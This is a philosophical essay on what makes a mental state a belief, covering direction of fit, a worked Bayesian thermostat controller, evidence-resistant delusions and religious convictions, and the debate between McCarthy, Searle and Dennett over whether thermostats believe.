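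The other option is to define a belief as whatever tends to disappear when any kind of state with the opposite content arrives. This definition is too broad because it counts some intentions and desires as beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to remove an intention to visit Paris, and a settled contentment with not having seen it tends to remove the desire to see it.

The circularity may not matter. Lloyd Humberstone, who wrote about Smith's proposal in 1992, thought that Smith wasn't trying to analyse the concept of belief, though Sobel and Copp think he was. Lewis's method also allows a functionalist to define belief, perception and taking something as evidence together. Sobel and Copp don't reject functionalism, and they expect a successful version to define beliefs by a variety of roles, including their role in inference. On most readings, I think they have refuted only the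 narrower idea that we can tell whether a single state is a belief just by seeing how it reacts to a contrary appearance.

To apply Smith's test to a thermometer, we have to decide what counts as a perception. If warmth at the bulb counts, the thermometer passes more reliably than people do, because that warmth always gets rid of a low reading. The human counterexamples mostly depend on an ability to disregard how things appear, which the thermometer lacks. If perceptions must be mental states, the thermometer fails, but only because we have already assumed that it has no mind.

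### Intentions and norms

Humberstone's own account, in *Direction of Fit* (1992), appeals to intentions in the background of a person's beliefs and desires. With B for believing, W for wanting and the stroke for "given that", it is:

Belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

Desire: Intend(p / Wp)

On Humberstone's analysis, a believer intends not to believe p, given that p is false, and someone with a desire intends that p be so, given that she wants it. This handles the driver and Fred better than Smith's test does, because both may intend to avoid false beliefs and think they are succeeding. The account of desire is less plausible, because a man trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette without intending to get one. Intentions are also supposed to make the world match them, so the account explains direction of fit using a state that already has one. In *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012),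 Gregory argues that Humberstone's analysis faces a problem like the standard one for Smith's.

Humberstone's account clearly excludes a thermometer, because a thermometer doesn't intend anything. The person who hung it may well intend that it not read 20°C when the room is colder, but that intention is hers. The account probably excludes Ramsey's chicken too. To have a belief about caterpillars, the chicken would need an intention about its own beliefs, and it probably has none.

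Others think direction of fit concerns what ought to happen, and Anscombe's example is indeed about where the mistake lies. On a simple version of this normative view, a belief that p ought to disappear when one has a contrary perception. Law notes that illusions refute this too, since in his example he ought to go on believing that the lines are equal even though they look unequal. He suggests limiting the rule to perceptions that one has no independent reason to doubt, but then the rule amounts to the familiar advice to proportion belief to evidence.

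Nick Zangwill and Gregory give more careful versions. Zangwill proposed in 1998 that a state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would make the state rational, and a desire that p only if the state would by itself make it rational to intend to bring p about. Gregory defines a desire that P as a state that, if P isn't so, gives one "a subjective reason to make P the case" (quoted in Paar 2025, *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*). Beliefs, on his version, are states that one has reason to change in light of the world.

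Sobel and Copp object that Zangwill's "perceptual experience" raises the old dilemma, because an experience that the person takes to be illusory doesn't make the belief rational. They also think normative accounts get the order of explanation wrong. They argue that something about beliefs must explain why they ought to track the world, just as non-moral facts about a killing explain why murder is wrong. This argument isn't decisive, because in chess, being a bishop just is being a piece that may move only diagonally, and no further fact about the wood explains the rule. But people made up the rules of chess, and a defender of the normative view would have to explain where the rules for belief come from.

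A standard of correctness can apply to something without a mind. The detective's notebook can contain mistakes, and so can a thermometer's readings, because people use both as records. Zangwill's and Gregory's versions are more restrictive, since only something that can be rational or have reasons could satisfy them. They rule out the thermometer on the assumption that it can't be rational or have reasons.

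The normative view also makes it easier for one state to have both directions of fit. Law imagines someone who will win a vast sum if she believes that pixies are marching along the wall. If she comes to believe it, the evidence gives her a reason to give up the belief, and the prize gives her a practical reason to keep it. Gregory goes further in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, arguing that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. Such a state responds to evidence about reasons and can also motivate action. So the fact that a single part of a machine both registers the temperature and drives the heating may not show that it isn't a belief.

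### A Bayesian controller

Probability theory offers a way to define support without saying that anyone recognises it. Evidence E supports a claim H, relative to a set of credences, if the credence in H given E is higher than the credence in H alone. Conditionalization then says how to respond to E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating on evidence as a procedure. Credences in possibilities that conflict with the evidence drop to zero, and the rest are multiplied by the same factor so that they again sum to 1. If one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another before the evidence, it still is afterwards.

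Suppose a heating controller begins with a credence of 0.5 that the room is cold. Its sensor reads "cold" with probability 0.9 in a cold room and 0.2 in a warm one. Multiplying these figures gives the controller's credence in each combination of room and reading:

| Possibility | Before any reading | After a "cold" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cold room, "cold" reading | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Cold room, "not cold" reading | 0.05 | 0 |
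| Warm room, "cold" reading | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Warm room, "not cold" reading | 0.40 | 0 |

The credences of the two remaining possibilities added up to 0.55, so the controller divides each credence by 0.55. Its credence that the room is cold is now 0.82. A second "cold" reading raises it to 0.95, provided the sensor's errors are independent and the temperature hasn't changed. If the first reading had been "not cold", the credence would have been 0.05/0.45, or 0.11.

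The controller also chooses whether to heat. Let p be its credence that the room is cold, and suppose the loss is 3 for leaving a cold room unheated and 1 for heating a warm room. The expected loss is 3p without heating and 1 − p with heating, so the controller heats when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.25. It therefore heats after a "cold" reading and turns the furnace off if its first reading is "not cold".

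This seems to satisfy both clauses of the dual-role definition. The credence makes the controller act in ways that serve its goals if the room is cold, and it rises and falls with the evidence. The controller also has something like the two directions of fit, since readings change the credence but not the costs. If heating a warm room cost 6 instead of 1, the same credences would lead to different actions, because the controller wouldn't turn on the heat until p was above two thirds.

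Unlike the thermometer, the controller can also keep the same output despite a contrary reading. After two "cold" readings and one "not cold", its credence is still 0.72, which is high enough to keep the furnace on. This is a little like the driver who sees a puddle and still believes the road is dry.

Some researchers already describe such systems in terms of belief. Active inference is a theory in which an agent updates a probabilistic model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) reports that "belief" and "probability distribution" have become interchangeable in this theory. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that these agents preserve the traditional division between beliefs and desires, because they have preferences as well as expectations. This is a reasonable claim about how the agents work. But if "belief"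 just means a probability distribution, the controller has beliefs by definition, and this doesn't tell us whether it has beliefs in the sense that people do.

The controller's arithmetic needn't involve anything that looks like reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that conditionalization requires credences to change only *as if* one followed the procedure, so any mechanism with the same results will do. For example, a water tank could gain 1.50 litres for each "cold" reading and lose 2.08 for each "not cold" reading, with a float that runs the furnace until the water is more than 1.10 litres below its starting level. These numbers are the natural logarithms of 4.5, 8 and 3. A "cold" reading multiplies the odds that the room is cold by 4.5, a "not cold" reading divides them by 8, and the furnace should stop when the odds fall below 1 to 3. Adding logarithms is equivalent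 to multiplying odds, so the tank conditionalizes as long as it doesn't overflow or run dry.

If the tank has no beliefs, then following a rational rule isn't enough to distinguish belief from routine updating. A controller that carried out every step of the calculation explicitly would still be applying a fixed rule to its input, even if this counted as following the rule, as a believer does, rather than merely conforming to it. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides updating into the arrival of the evidence, which isn't an inference, and the inference from it. The controller's input corresponds to the arrival of the evidence, and its calculation corresponds to the inference.

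Conditionalization doesn't even guarantee that a system responds well to evidence. If the controller's designer had entered the sensor's two probabilities the wrong way round, a "cold" reading would lower its credence that the room is cold to 0.18, even though the arithmetic was correct. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about someone who has seen a hundred black ravens. Her initial credences determine whether she should become more or less confident that the next one will be black. A controller that started with a credence of 0 or 1 that the room is cold would never change that credence, however many readings it conditionalized on.

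A better controller could allow for a faulty sensor. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.1 that the sensor has jammed and will read "cold" whatever the temperature. Its credence that the room is currently cold rises to 0.88 after three consecutive "cold" readings, then falls to 0.81 after ten and 0.68 after twenty. Even in a cold room, a working sensor would probably have produced at least one "not cold" reading by then, so a long unbroken run suggests that the sensor has jammed.

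The same input raises the credence at first and lowers it later, depending on what it supports. The controller therefore nearly satisfies the weaker version of support, which the thermometer failed, but it does so by fixed arithmetic and only for the one fault its designer anticipated. A person who found the sensor in the fridge would discount its readings even if nobody had warned her about fridges. A larger program might do that too, and it would also be following rules.

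## Beliefs that resist evidence

Some human convictions seem almost as fixed as the credence of a heating controller that starts out certain the room is cold. If these convictions are beliefs, then a state can be a belief without responding to evidence, and the second clause of the dual-role definition is false.

Philosophers usually test the clause on clinical delusions. A man with the Capgras delusion thinks that an impostor has taken his wife's place. He may admit that the woman looks exactly like his wife and remembers holidays they took decades ago, yet still insist that she is someone else. A common explanation is that he recognises the face but no longer has the feeling that normally comes with it. Patients sometimes act on such delusions. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores 2021) cites a review of 260 cases in which 18% of the patients had attacked someone.

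Religious and political convictions can be nearly as hard to shift. Someone may pray for years without result and remain sure that God answers prayers. Flores (2025), in *Identity-Protective Reasoning*, attributes some of this resistance to people's wish to protect their identity, which often makes them reluctant to change their minds when evidence threatens a belief tied to their politics, nationality or gender.

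These cases bring three plausible claims into conflict:

1. Delusions and the most stubborn religious and political convictions are beliefs.
2. Beliefs are by nature responsive to evidence.
3. These states aren't responsive to evidence.

At least one of the claims must be false, and each has its opponents.

### Dropping the evidence clause

Lisa Bortolotti denies that responding to evidence is essential to belief. As Flores reconstructs the argument, delusions are beliefs, yet they don't respond to evidence.

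A major reason to call delusions beliefs is that doing so helps explain what patients do. If a Capgras patient believes that someone close to him has been replaced by an impostor, we can understand why he is distressed, might attack the supposed impostor, and makes up stories to explain how much the impostor knows. There is also no sharp line between delusions and ordinary stubbornness. Supporters of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory said that senior Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington, D.C. Their conviction looks about as detached from the evidence as many delusions, but psychiatrists don't count it as one. If it is a belief, it would be odd for delusions to be an entirely different kind of state.

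Dropping the evidence clause leaves only action guidance in the definition, which doesn't rule out pretence or the nurse's policy of treating every blood sample as infected. Bortolotti's side would need some other way to exclude them. One compromise is to say that beliefs typically respond to evidence but needn't always, much as birds typically fly. Flores is open to this but prefers a strict requirement, in the hope of giving psychologists a clearer taxonomy.

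### A separate attitude for religion

Neil Van Leeuwen rejects the first claim for many religious and ideological convictions. He distinguishes factual belief, the ordinary kind, from "religious credence", a reverential attitude that helps make someone a member of a group. ("Credence" here does not mean a number from 0 to 1.) He thinks religious credence works more like imagining than like factual belief.

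He gives an example in a comment on Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*. It is September 1977, a month after Elvis Presley's death, and Sam and Terry would both say that Elvis is alive. Sam hasn't seen the news and is planning to look up his concert schedule. Terry has heard the news and "rejected" it, and has set up a shrine to him. One newspaper would change Sam's mind, whereas more evidence might only make Terry more devoted. Their attitudes have the same content but differ in what changes them and what they lead to, so a functionalist has good reason to separate them.

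Van Leeuwen doesn't think all religious conviction is like Terry's. People can factually believe a religious doctrine, and he regards how often they do as an empirical question.

Neil Levy thinks a single kind of belief can explain most of these differences. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, he argues that people resist evidence on such topics largely because they got their beliefs from sources they trust. His example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, but when Marilyn vos Savant said so in a magazine column, more than 10,000 readers wrote in to deride her. A reader who couldn't follow the explanation should still have deferred to her and then held firm against his own intuition and his friends' objections.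 He would look stubborn, but he would be giving more weight to what he takes to be the better evidence.

Levy also thinks that people often don't believe what they report. Schaffner and Luks showed participants photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's first inauguration and at Barack Obama's, and asked which showed more people. A substantial minority of Trump voters chose the Trump photograph, though Obama's crowd was visibly larger, probably to express support for Trump. Levy and his colleagues invented a conspiracy theory in which the Canadian army was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 participants who endorsed it, 68% also said that man-made global warming is a hoax. Answers like these may make bizarre beliefs seem more common than they are.

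This is a useful warning about surveys, but it doesn't explain Terry's case. If she just trusted another source over the newspapers, she would presumably be checking the concert schedule too. The warning helps even less with the Capgras patient, because the people he would normally trust all tell him that the woman is his wife, and a patient who attacks her is unlikely to be joking.

### Helton's argument

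Grace Helton and Carolina Flores reject the third claim for many of these states. A person may be able to revise a belief in response to evidence even if something usually prevents her, just as sugar is still soluble when it fails to dissolve in saturated water. Philosophers say that the obstacle *masks* her capacity.

Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that every belief comes with this ability:

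1. If someone believes p and has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence that not-p, she has a prima facie rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. If she has a prima facie rational obligation to revise a mental state, she can revise it, given the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So if someone believes p and has such evidence, she can revise the belief, given those mechanisms and skills.

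Evidence is undefeated if nothing else the believer knows cancels it. An obligation is prima facie if other obligations can outweigh it. A mother who sees footage of her daughter shoplifting may have a moral duty to take the girl's word, but she still has a rational obligation to change her mind.

The first premise rests on ordinary cases like this one and on a contrast with other attitudes. Helton imagines someone at a dull philosophy talk who amuses herself with the thought that she rules Sweden. She has excellent evidence that she doesn't, but she isn't irrational to carry on. For the second premise, Helton points out that a person who can't read Mandarin has no obligation to revise her beliefs in light of a Mandarin text. One could reply that she lacks the evidence, since she doesn't know what the text says. So Helton adds a mathematician partway through a long proof, who has all the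 evidence she needs but isn't obliged to draw the conclusion because she is already at the limit of what she can hold in her head.

The relevant ability needn't be voluntary, since people can fall asleep or recognise a friend's voice without being able to do so at will. But it must be an ability the person has now, so being able to take a Mandarin course doesn't count as being able to speak Mandarin. Flukes don't count either, because the person must succeed in some range of situations in which her psychology is much as it actually is. For an octopus or a machine, the relevant mechanisms are its own.

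Other mental states needn't stay the same. Suppose a juror finds a defendant repugnant, dwells on the most incriminating evidence, and comes to believe he is guilty, although the evidence as a whole suggests he is innocent. As long as the juror loathes him, she can't change her mind. Helton still counts her as able to revise her belief, because loathing is a mental state and not a mechanism or a skill, and without it she would respond to the evidence. Schwitzgebel asked whether the requirement might be too weak to have much practical interest, and Helton replied that a state counts as revisable even if revising it takes years of exposure to the evidence.

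Some states do fail the test. In Helton's example, Sheryl correctly believes that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to give up this one view, though her thinking is otherwise intact. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, hears about it from friends, and even comes across the market one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays, and that her state must be something else, perhaps a supposition or a kind of pretence.

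That is hard to accept, because the state still guides what Sheryl does, says and infers. Helton argues that even these roles may not suffice for belief. In a novel, a teenager named Carolyn lives by an elaborate fantasy that her uncle is a vampire, which helps her cope with his abuse of her. She acts on the fantasy and reasons from it, but plausibly doesn't believe it, because her belief about what he really does sustains it. Sheryl's state has no such belief behind it, so the comparison is limited.

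Helton's claim also has a consequence for the action clause. Michael Bishop, another commentator, raised the case of a gambler who bets on three propositions but can't revise the third because it is too complex. Helton replied that the gambler accepts all three but believes only the first two, and that acceptance explains all his bets. She agreed that beliefs therefore guide action because they belong to a wider class of attitudes that treat something as true, not because they are beliefs. On this view, the action clause mainly identifies the wider class, and the evidence clause does the most to distinguish belief within it.

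Van Leeuwen agrees with much of Helton's conclusion but objects to her argument for it. Suppose a couple say that their dog, Ireland, ought to come when they call. If "ought" implies "can", then Ireland can come. But if she is deaf, the couple were wrong, so we would have to examine the dog before accepting that she ought to come. Helton replies that she does look at the facts, and that she would give up the revisability view if it turned out that people could revise hardly any of their convictions.

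Helton already treats another proposed norm in this way, the one that people ought to form beliefs only on good evidence, which seems plausible. There is some experimental support for the idea that people automatically believe whatever they entertain and reject it only afterwards. If so, and if people can't do otherwise, the norm would imply that they have few or no beliefs, so she rejects it.

Flores objects to the first premise. She thinks that animals have beliefs but aren't under obligations, so not every believer *ought* to revise. She thinks having a belief implies only that one can evaluate it by how well it responds to evidence. This weaker premise would undermine Helton's argument, because a thing can fall short of a standard it is unable to meet. A broken watch is inaccurate even though it can't keep time. Sheryl's state could likewise be a very bad belief.

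Flores reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the concept of belief is for. One of its functions, she argues, is to identify which attitudes we can change by offering evidence. Calling Sheryl's state a belief would wrongly suggest to her friends that it is worth showing her the flyer again. But people also use the concept to predict behaviour, and "she believes the market is on Fridays" works well for that purpose. Flores replies that other attitudes, such as desires, also help to predict behaviour, so this function alone can't distinguish beliefs from other states. That is true, but it doesn't show that the missing criterion is the ability to respond to evidence.

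### Do people have the capacity?

Belief may or may not require a capacity to respond to evidence, but whether people with stubborn convictions have that capacity is an empirical question. Flores compares the capacity to being able to run ten kilometres in under forty minutes. A runner has that ability if she would do it when rested, uninjured and trying hard, even if she rarely does. Likewise, someone with a delusion has the capacity if she would respond reasonably to evidence without interference from exhaustion, strong motives, cognitive biases and the like.

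Schwind and colleagues studied ordinary opinions by asking participants how far they favoured using medicine to enhance healthy people's abilities. Participants saw short descriptions of eight arguments, four on each side, and chose one to read. Most picked an argument they already agreed with, and their views barely moved. In another version, the experimenters encouraged participants to read an argument from the other side, and those who did so moderated their views. Helton takes this to show that the original opinions were revisable all along. The experiment does show this, but participants in the first version had mostly avoided the contrary evidence, whereas delusions are puzzling because people encounter contrary evidence and still don't respond to it.

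The findings on people who do encounter the evidence are mixed. Todd Woodward and his collaborators found that people with schizophrenia adjust their strongly held beliefs to contrary evidence much less than other people do, even on topics unrelated to their delusions. The researchers described them as "less able" to revise false convictions, which Flores thinks goes beyond the data. The same people respond normally to supporting evidence, do adjust somewhat to contrary evidence, and in some other tasks adjust too much. They also tend to find a wide range of explanations plausible, including ones that most people would dismiss. Evidence will have less effect on someone who can think of several acceptable ways to explain it away.

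Delusional patients often try to explain evidence away. One woman with the Cotard delusion, J.K., was sure that she was dead. When asked about her heartbeat and full bladder, she said that she had these feelings even though she was dead, so they couldn't be evidence that she was alive. She agreed that her questioners wouldn't have such feelings if *they* were dead. She saw what the evidence would normally show but made an exception for herself.

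Other patients avoid the evidence, and Flores argues that this would make little sense if it couldn't change their minds. She attributes another explanation to Andy Egan, that patients may avoid evidence because they don't want to discover that it leaves them unmoved. Flores replies that this would require them to have views about their own insensitivity to evidence, and that it doesn't match what some of them report. One man recalled being afraid to check his ideas against reality in case they were "deflated".

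Some delusions weaken or disappear when patients consider evidence against them. LU, another patient who thought she was dead, told an interviewer that she had known her grandmother was dead because her grandmother's eyes were closed and she didn't move. LU admitted that she was moving and talking, and became less sure that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. A Capgras patient described wondering how the supposed impostor could know about things that had happened forty years earlier, and working out that she had been Mary all along. Flores gives most weight to cognitive behavioural therapy, which has a fairly high success rate. In this therapy, patients examine the evidence for their delusions with a therapist.

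None of these findings is conclusive on its own. LU might have recovered that week anyway, and therapy may help partly by making patients less frightened. Together, the findings make it likely that many people with delusions can respond to the evidence against them. Flores extends this conclusion to all delusions, or at least the vast majority, which is less secure. The patients who recover in therapy may be the ones who could already respond to evidence, so we can infer little from them about patients who don't recover.

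### Telling a masked capacity from an absent one

If the evidence clause requires only a capacity to respond to evidence, how often a state changes is a poor guide to whether it is a belief. Flores mentions caterpillars that find food by climbing trees towards the light. When more light enters one eye, the legs on that side slow down and the body turns that way. The caterpillar adjusts constantly, but if there is a lamp at the foot of the tree, it climbs down and starves. Flores concludes that it lacks the capacity to respond to evidence. She thinks bees do have this capacity, because they appear to build mental maps and revise them when another bee's dance indicates where there is pollen. By this standard, a heating controller that can allow for a jammed sensor seems closer to the bee than to the caterpillar.

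Conversely, a state that hardly ever changes may still be responsive to evidence. Suppose one heating controller starts with a credence of 1 that the room is cold, and another with a credence of 0.999999. Both use the sensor from the earlier example, in which each "not cold" reading divides the odds by 8. In a cold house, the two will almost certainly behave alike for as long as they run. In a warm house, the first will never turn the furnace off, while the second will turn it off if its first eight readings are all "not cold". Telling them apart requires giving both strong evidence that the room is warm.

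With people, one also has to remove whatever might be masking the capacity. According to Flores, an attitude isn't a belief if someone could receive evidence in good conditions, with no masks, and still not respond rationally. Imagining fails this test, since people can go on imagining what they plainly see to be false. But the test is only informative if one can say in advance what the masks are. Otherwise, whenever a conviction survives the evidence, someone can still call it a belief by attributing its survival to an undiscovered mask.

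The change must also depend on what the evidence supports. If an hour's talk about the weather would have cured LU just as well, we can't infer from her recovery whether she could respond to reasons. Flores adds that a single piece of evidence can change a belief, whereas attitudes governed only by association, as aliefs are often thought to be, need repeated experience to change. This distinction may be hard to draw. Helton also wanted to exclude states that change only through Pavlovian training, but when a commenter objected that sophisticated associative systems can implement rational thought, she conceded that "Pavlovian" was a placeholder.

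Visual illusions are a fairly clear case in which the capacity to revise in response to evidence is absent rather than masked. Helton (2015), in *Two Worlds, One Mind*, notes that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even for perception researchers who have seen it many times. Similarly, people watching a short film by Heider and Simmel see simple shapes as acting on intentions, although they know that shapes have none. These viewers have the evidence, accept it, and have no apparent motive to resist it. Since nothing is left that could be masking the capacity, the best explanation is that the appearance isn't the kind of state that such evidence can revise.

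When the obstacle to revising a belief is physical, it is harder to tell whether the capacity to revise it is lost or only masked. Helton treats Sheryl's lesion as removing her ability to revise her view of the market. But suppose a surgeon repaired the damage and the next flyer changed her mind. The operation could have restored a lost capacity, or the lesion could have been masking one she still had. The question matters because some delusions follow brain damage. Flores argues that patients are unlikely to lose the capacity when a delusion begins and regain it when the delusion ends. This is plausible for LU, whose delusion seemed to end because of a conversation. If a delusion ends only after surgery or medication, the recovery is compatible with either account.

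## Whether a thermostat believes

Sheryl's conviction about the farmers' market still guides what she does, but evidence no longer changes it, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a belief. A thermostat's inner state seems both to guide what the thermostat does and to change in response to evidence, yet most people feel sure that it isn't a belief.

An old-fashioned wall thermostat has a strip made of two thin layers of metal, one of which shrinks more than the other as the air cools. This makes the strip curl until it touches a contact and completes the circuit that starts the furnace. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes how far the strip must curl before the heat comes on. There is usually some slack, so the heat comes on when the room is a degree below the setting and goes off when it is a degree above. In between, the heat stays on or off as it was, which keeps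 the furnace from constantly switching.

Applied to this device, the dual-role definition gives a short argument:

1. Any state that guides a system's actions and responds to evidence is a belief.
2. In a cold room, the bend in the strip guides the thermostat's actions and responds to evidence.
3. So the thermostat believes that the room is cold.

A strict version of the evidence clause can exclude the thermostat. Like the thermometer in someone's hand, a thermostat above a lamp responds to warmth that is no evidence about the room, so one can deny that it responds to evidence at all. But the heating controller that allows for a jammed sensor comes closer to satisfying the strict version, and it is strange to call that a believer too.

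### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepted that a thermostat can have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he credited a simple thermostat with one goal, an acceptable temperature, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or fine. On his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on. It also doesn't need to understand the concept of being too cold, because "too cold" is only how people describe what it believes.

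McCarthy considers it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, since anyone can learn how the device works without doing so. Ascribing beliefs is most useful for systems whose structure we know very incompletely.

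McCarthy chose the thermostat because such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), a later magazine piece, compares the thermostat to the number 1 and a stone to 0. People who only ever thought about single objects would not need numbers, but a theory of numbers still has to include 1.

McCarthy found some modest benefits in ascribing beliefs even to thermostats. Different thermostats measure temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs fit all of them. Ascribing beliefs can also help people find faults. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed that it was cold, or whether the furnace's own thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a valve had stuck when a controller tried to shut off the hot water. McCarthy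 also wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because this might help with the repair. But with the wires cut, the thermostat's strip no longer controls anything, so to fit the dual-role definition he would have to treat the device like a paralysed person, who would act if not for the damage.

Ascribing beliefs is more useful with computer programs than with thermostats, even for someone who has the complete code. The code doesn't show the program's current state, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. If a shared computer won't run a user's job, she can check whether it believes her quota has run out while knowing little about how it works.

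As McCarthy says, these benefits all come from limits on what people can find out and calculate. The benefits are good reasons to talk about a machine's beliefs, but whether it has any depends on whether such talk is legitimate. "She believes the room is too cold" usually expresses much more about a person than it could about a thermostat, for instance that she would say so if asked. McCarthy refuses to discuss objections that a machine doesn't have a mental quality "unless it also does X", preferring to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. This is a sensible way to study machines, but it assumes that X is never part of believing.

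### A definition for judging ascriptions

McCarthy's general definition of belief asks for more than the thermostat example suggests. For a machine whose structure we know, we can write down a predicate B(s, p), meaning that the machine believes p when it is in state s. With a thermostat, for example, B would pair a tightly curled strip with "The room is too cold". McCarthy thought that no single formula of this kind could cover every machine. He therefore proposed a condition for judging such predicates:

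β(W, M, B)

This says that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. He called it a *second-order structural definition*: structural because it concerns the machine's internal states, and second-order because it applies to B as a whole and not to one belief at a time. B is better to the extent that

- the beliefs it ascribes include some of their own obvious consequences,
- they change in reasonable ways, through inference, observation or communication,
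- they are consistent with each other,
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals,
- the machine's assertions, if it makes any, are among its beliefs unless it has a reason to lie, and
- B ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state.

McCarthy adds that we will sometimes want to include beliefs about the machine's own knowledge. The conditions on change and on action resemble the two clauses of the dual-role definition. The thermostat's three beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to suitable action, but the thermostat does not reason or make assertions. The preference for fewer beliefs excludes stones, because we can explain everything a stone does without ascribing beliefs to it.

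On this definition, a machine believes p if every reasonably good B attributes that belief to it. McCarthy expected the good ones to agree. He compared finding them to breaking a cipher, where people can seldom prove that a solution is unique but almost never find two unless the message is very short. A thermostat is so simple that it is much like a very short message. McCarthy himself mentions a second way to describe it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it isn't clear which description is better.

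### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) thought McCarthy's conclusion so clearly false that any theory implying it must be false too. According to Searle, the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He would therefore reject the premise that any state with both roles is a belief. He admits that he asserts this without argument. By itself, the assertion needn't worry McCarthy, since theories sometimes overturn classifications that once seemed obvious, such as that whales are fish.

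Searle says that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he thinks that a thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", isn't even a candidate for these descriptions. A functionalist could treat some of these qualities as further roles to look for, and a machine might have them. For example, the Bayesian controller's credence can be strong or weak, although nothing about it seems anxious.

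Searle's more serious complaint is that if thermostats have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere". A theory of mind is supposed to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and this one can't. He thinks people talk about thermostats as if they had beliefs because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms of our own mental states, as when we say that an automatic door knows when to open.

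McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery, although Searle's list of supposed believers included the telephone, the light switch and the adding machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a system was useful only when it was the best way to express what someone knew about the system. For example, one might warn a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The child already understands what fooling someone means, and can work out that the furnace will go off.

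McCarthy is right that his theory still distinguishes between machines. But it attributes beliefs to both thermostats and people, and Searle wanted an account of how the two differ. A functionalist could supply one by adding conditions to the definition, such as a capacity for inference. This would separate people from thermostats, but it would not satisfy Searle, whose main argument is that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding or any other state that is about something. He thinks such states require causal powers equal to those of a brain.

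### Dennett's intentional strategy

Dennett also accepts that a thermostat has beliefs, at least of a minimal kind, but not because of what its strip does. In *True Believers* (1981), he starts from ways of predicting behaviour. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physical make-up, or just by assuming that it will do what its designer intended. With the intentional strategy, one instead

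1. treats the system as a rational agent,
2. works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose,
3. works out what it ought to want, on the same basis, and
4. predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

In practice, the second step means crediting the system with believing every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

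Dennett's strategy of predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires works well on people and most mammals. It even works a little on clams, which stay shut until convinced that the danger has passed. Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He claimed less in an earlier passage, quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), where he wrote that his definition of an intentional system "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them can explain and predict the system's behaviour.

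An obvious worry is that this strategy would work on anything. Dennett supposes that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett denies that the lectern is a believer because the strategy adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

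But an engineer doesn't need the strategy to predict a thermostat either. If having beliefs depended on whether an observer needed the strategy, the same thermostat could be a believer for a homeowner but not for an engineer, which Dennett finds intolerable. Robert Nozick raised the same problem for people by imagining Martians so clever that they can predict everything we do from physics, including the closing price on the stock exchange. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers. We would then seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limited intelligence.

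Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. Someone who doesn't see this misses a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

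Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and the Earthling hears her ask whether her husband is bringing the boss to dinner and tell him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the whole journey, including how the car will slow down at an intersection and avoid a collision. If the Martian doesn't think in terms of beliefs and desires, he will have no idea how the Earthling managed it with so little information.

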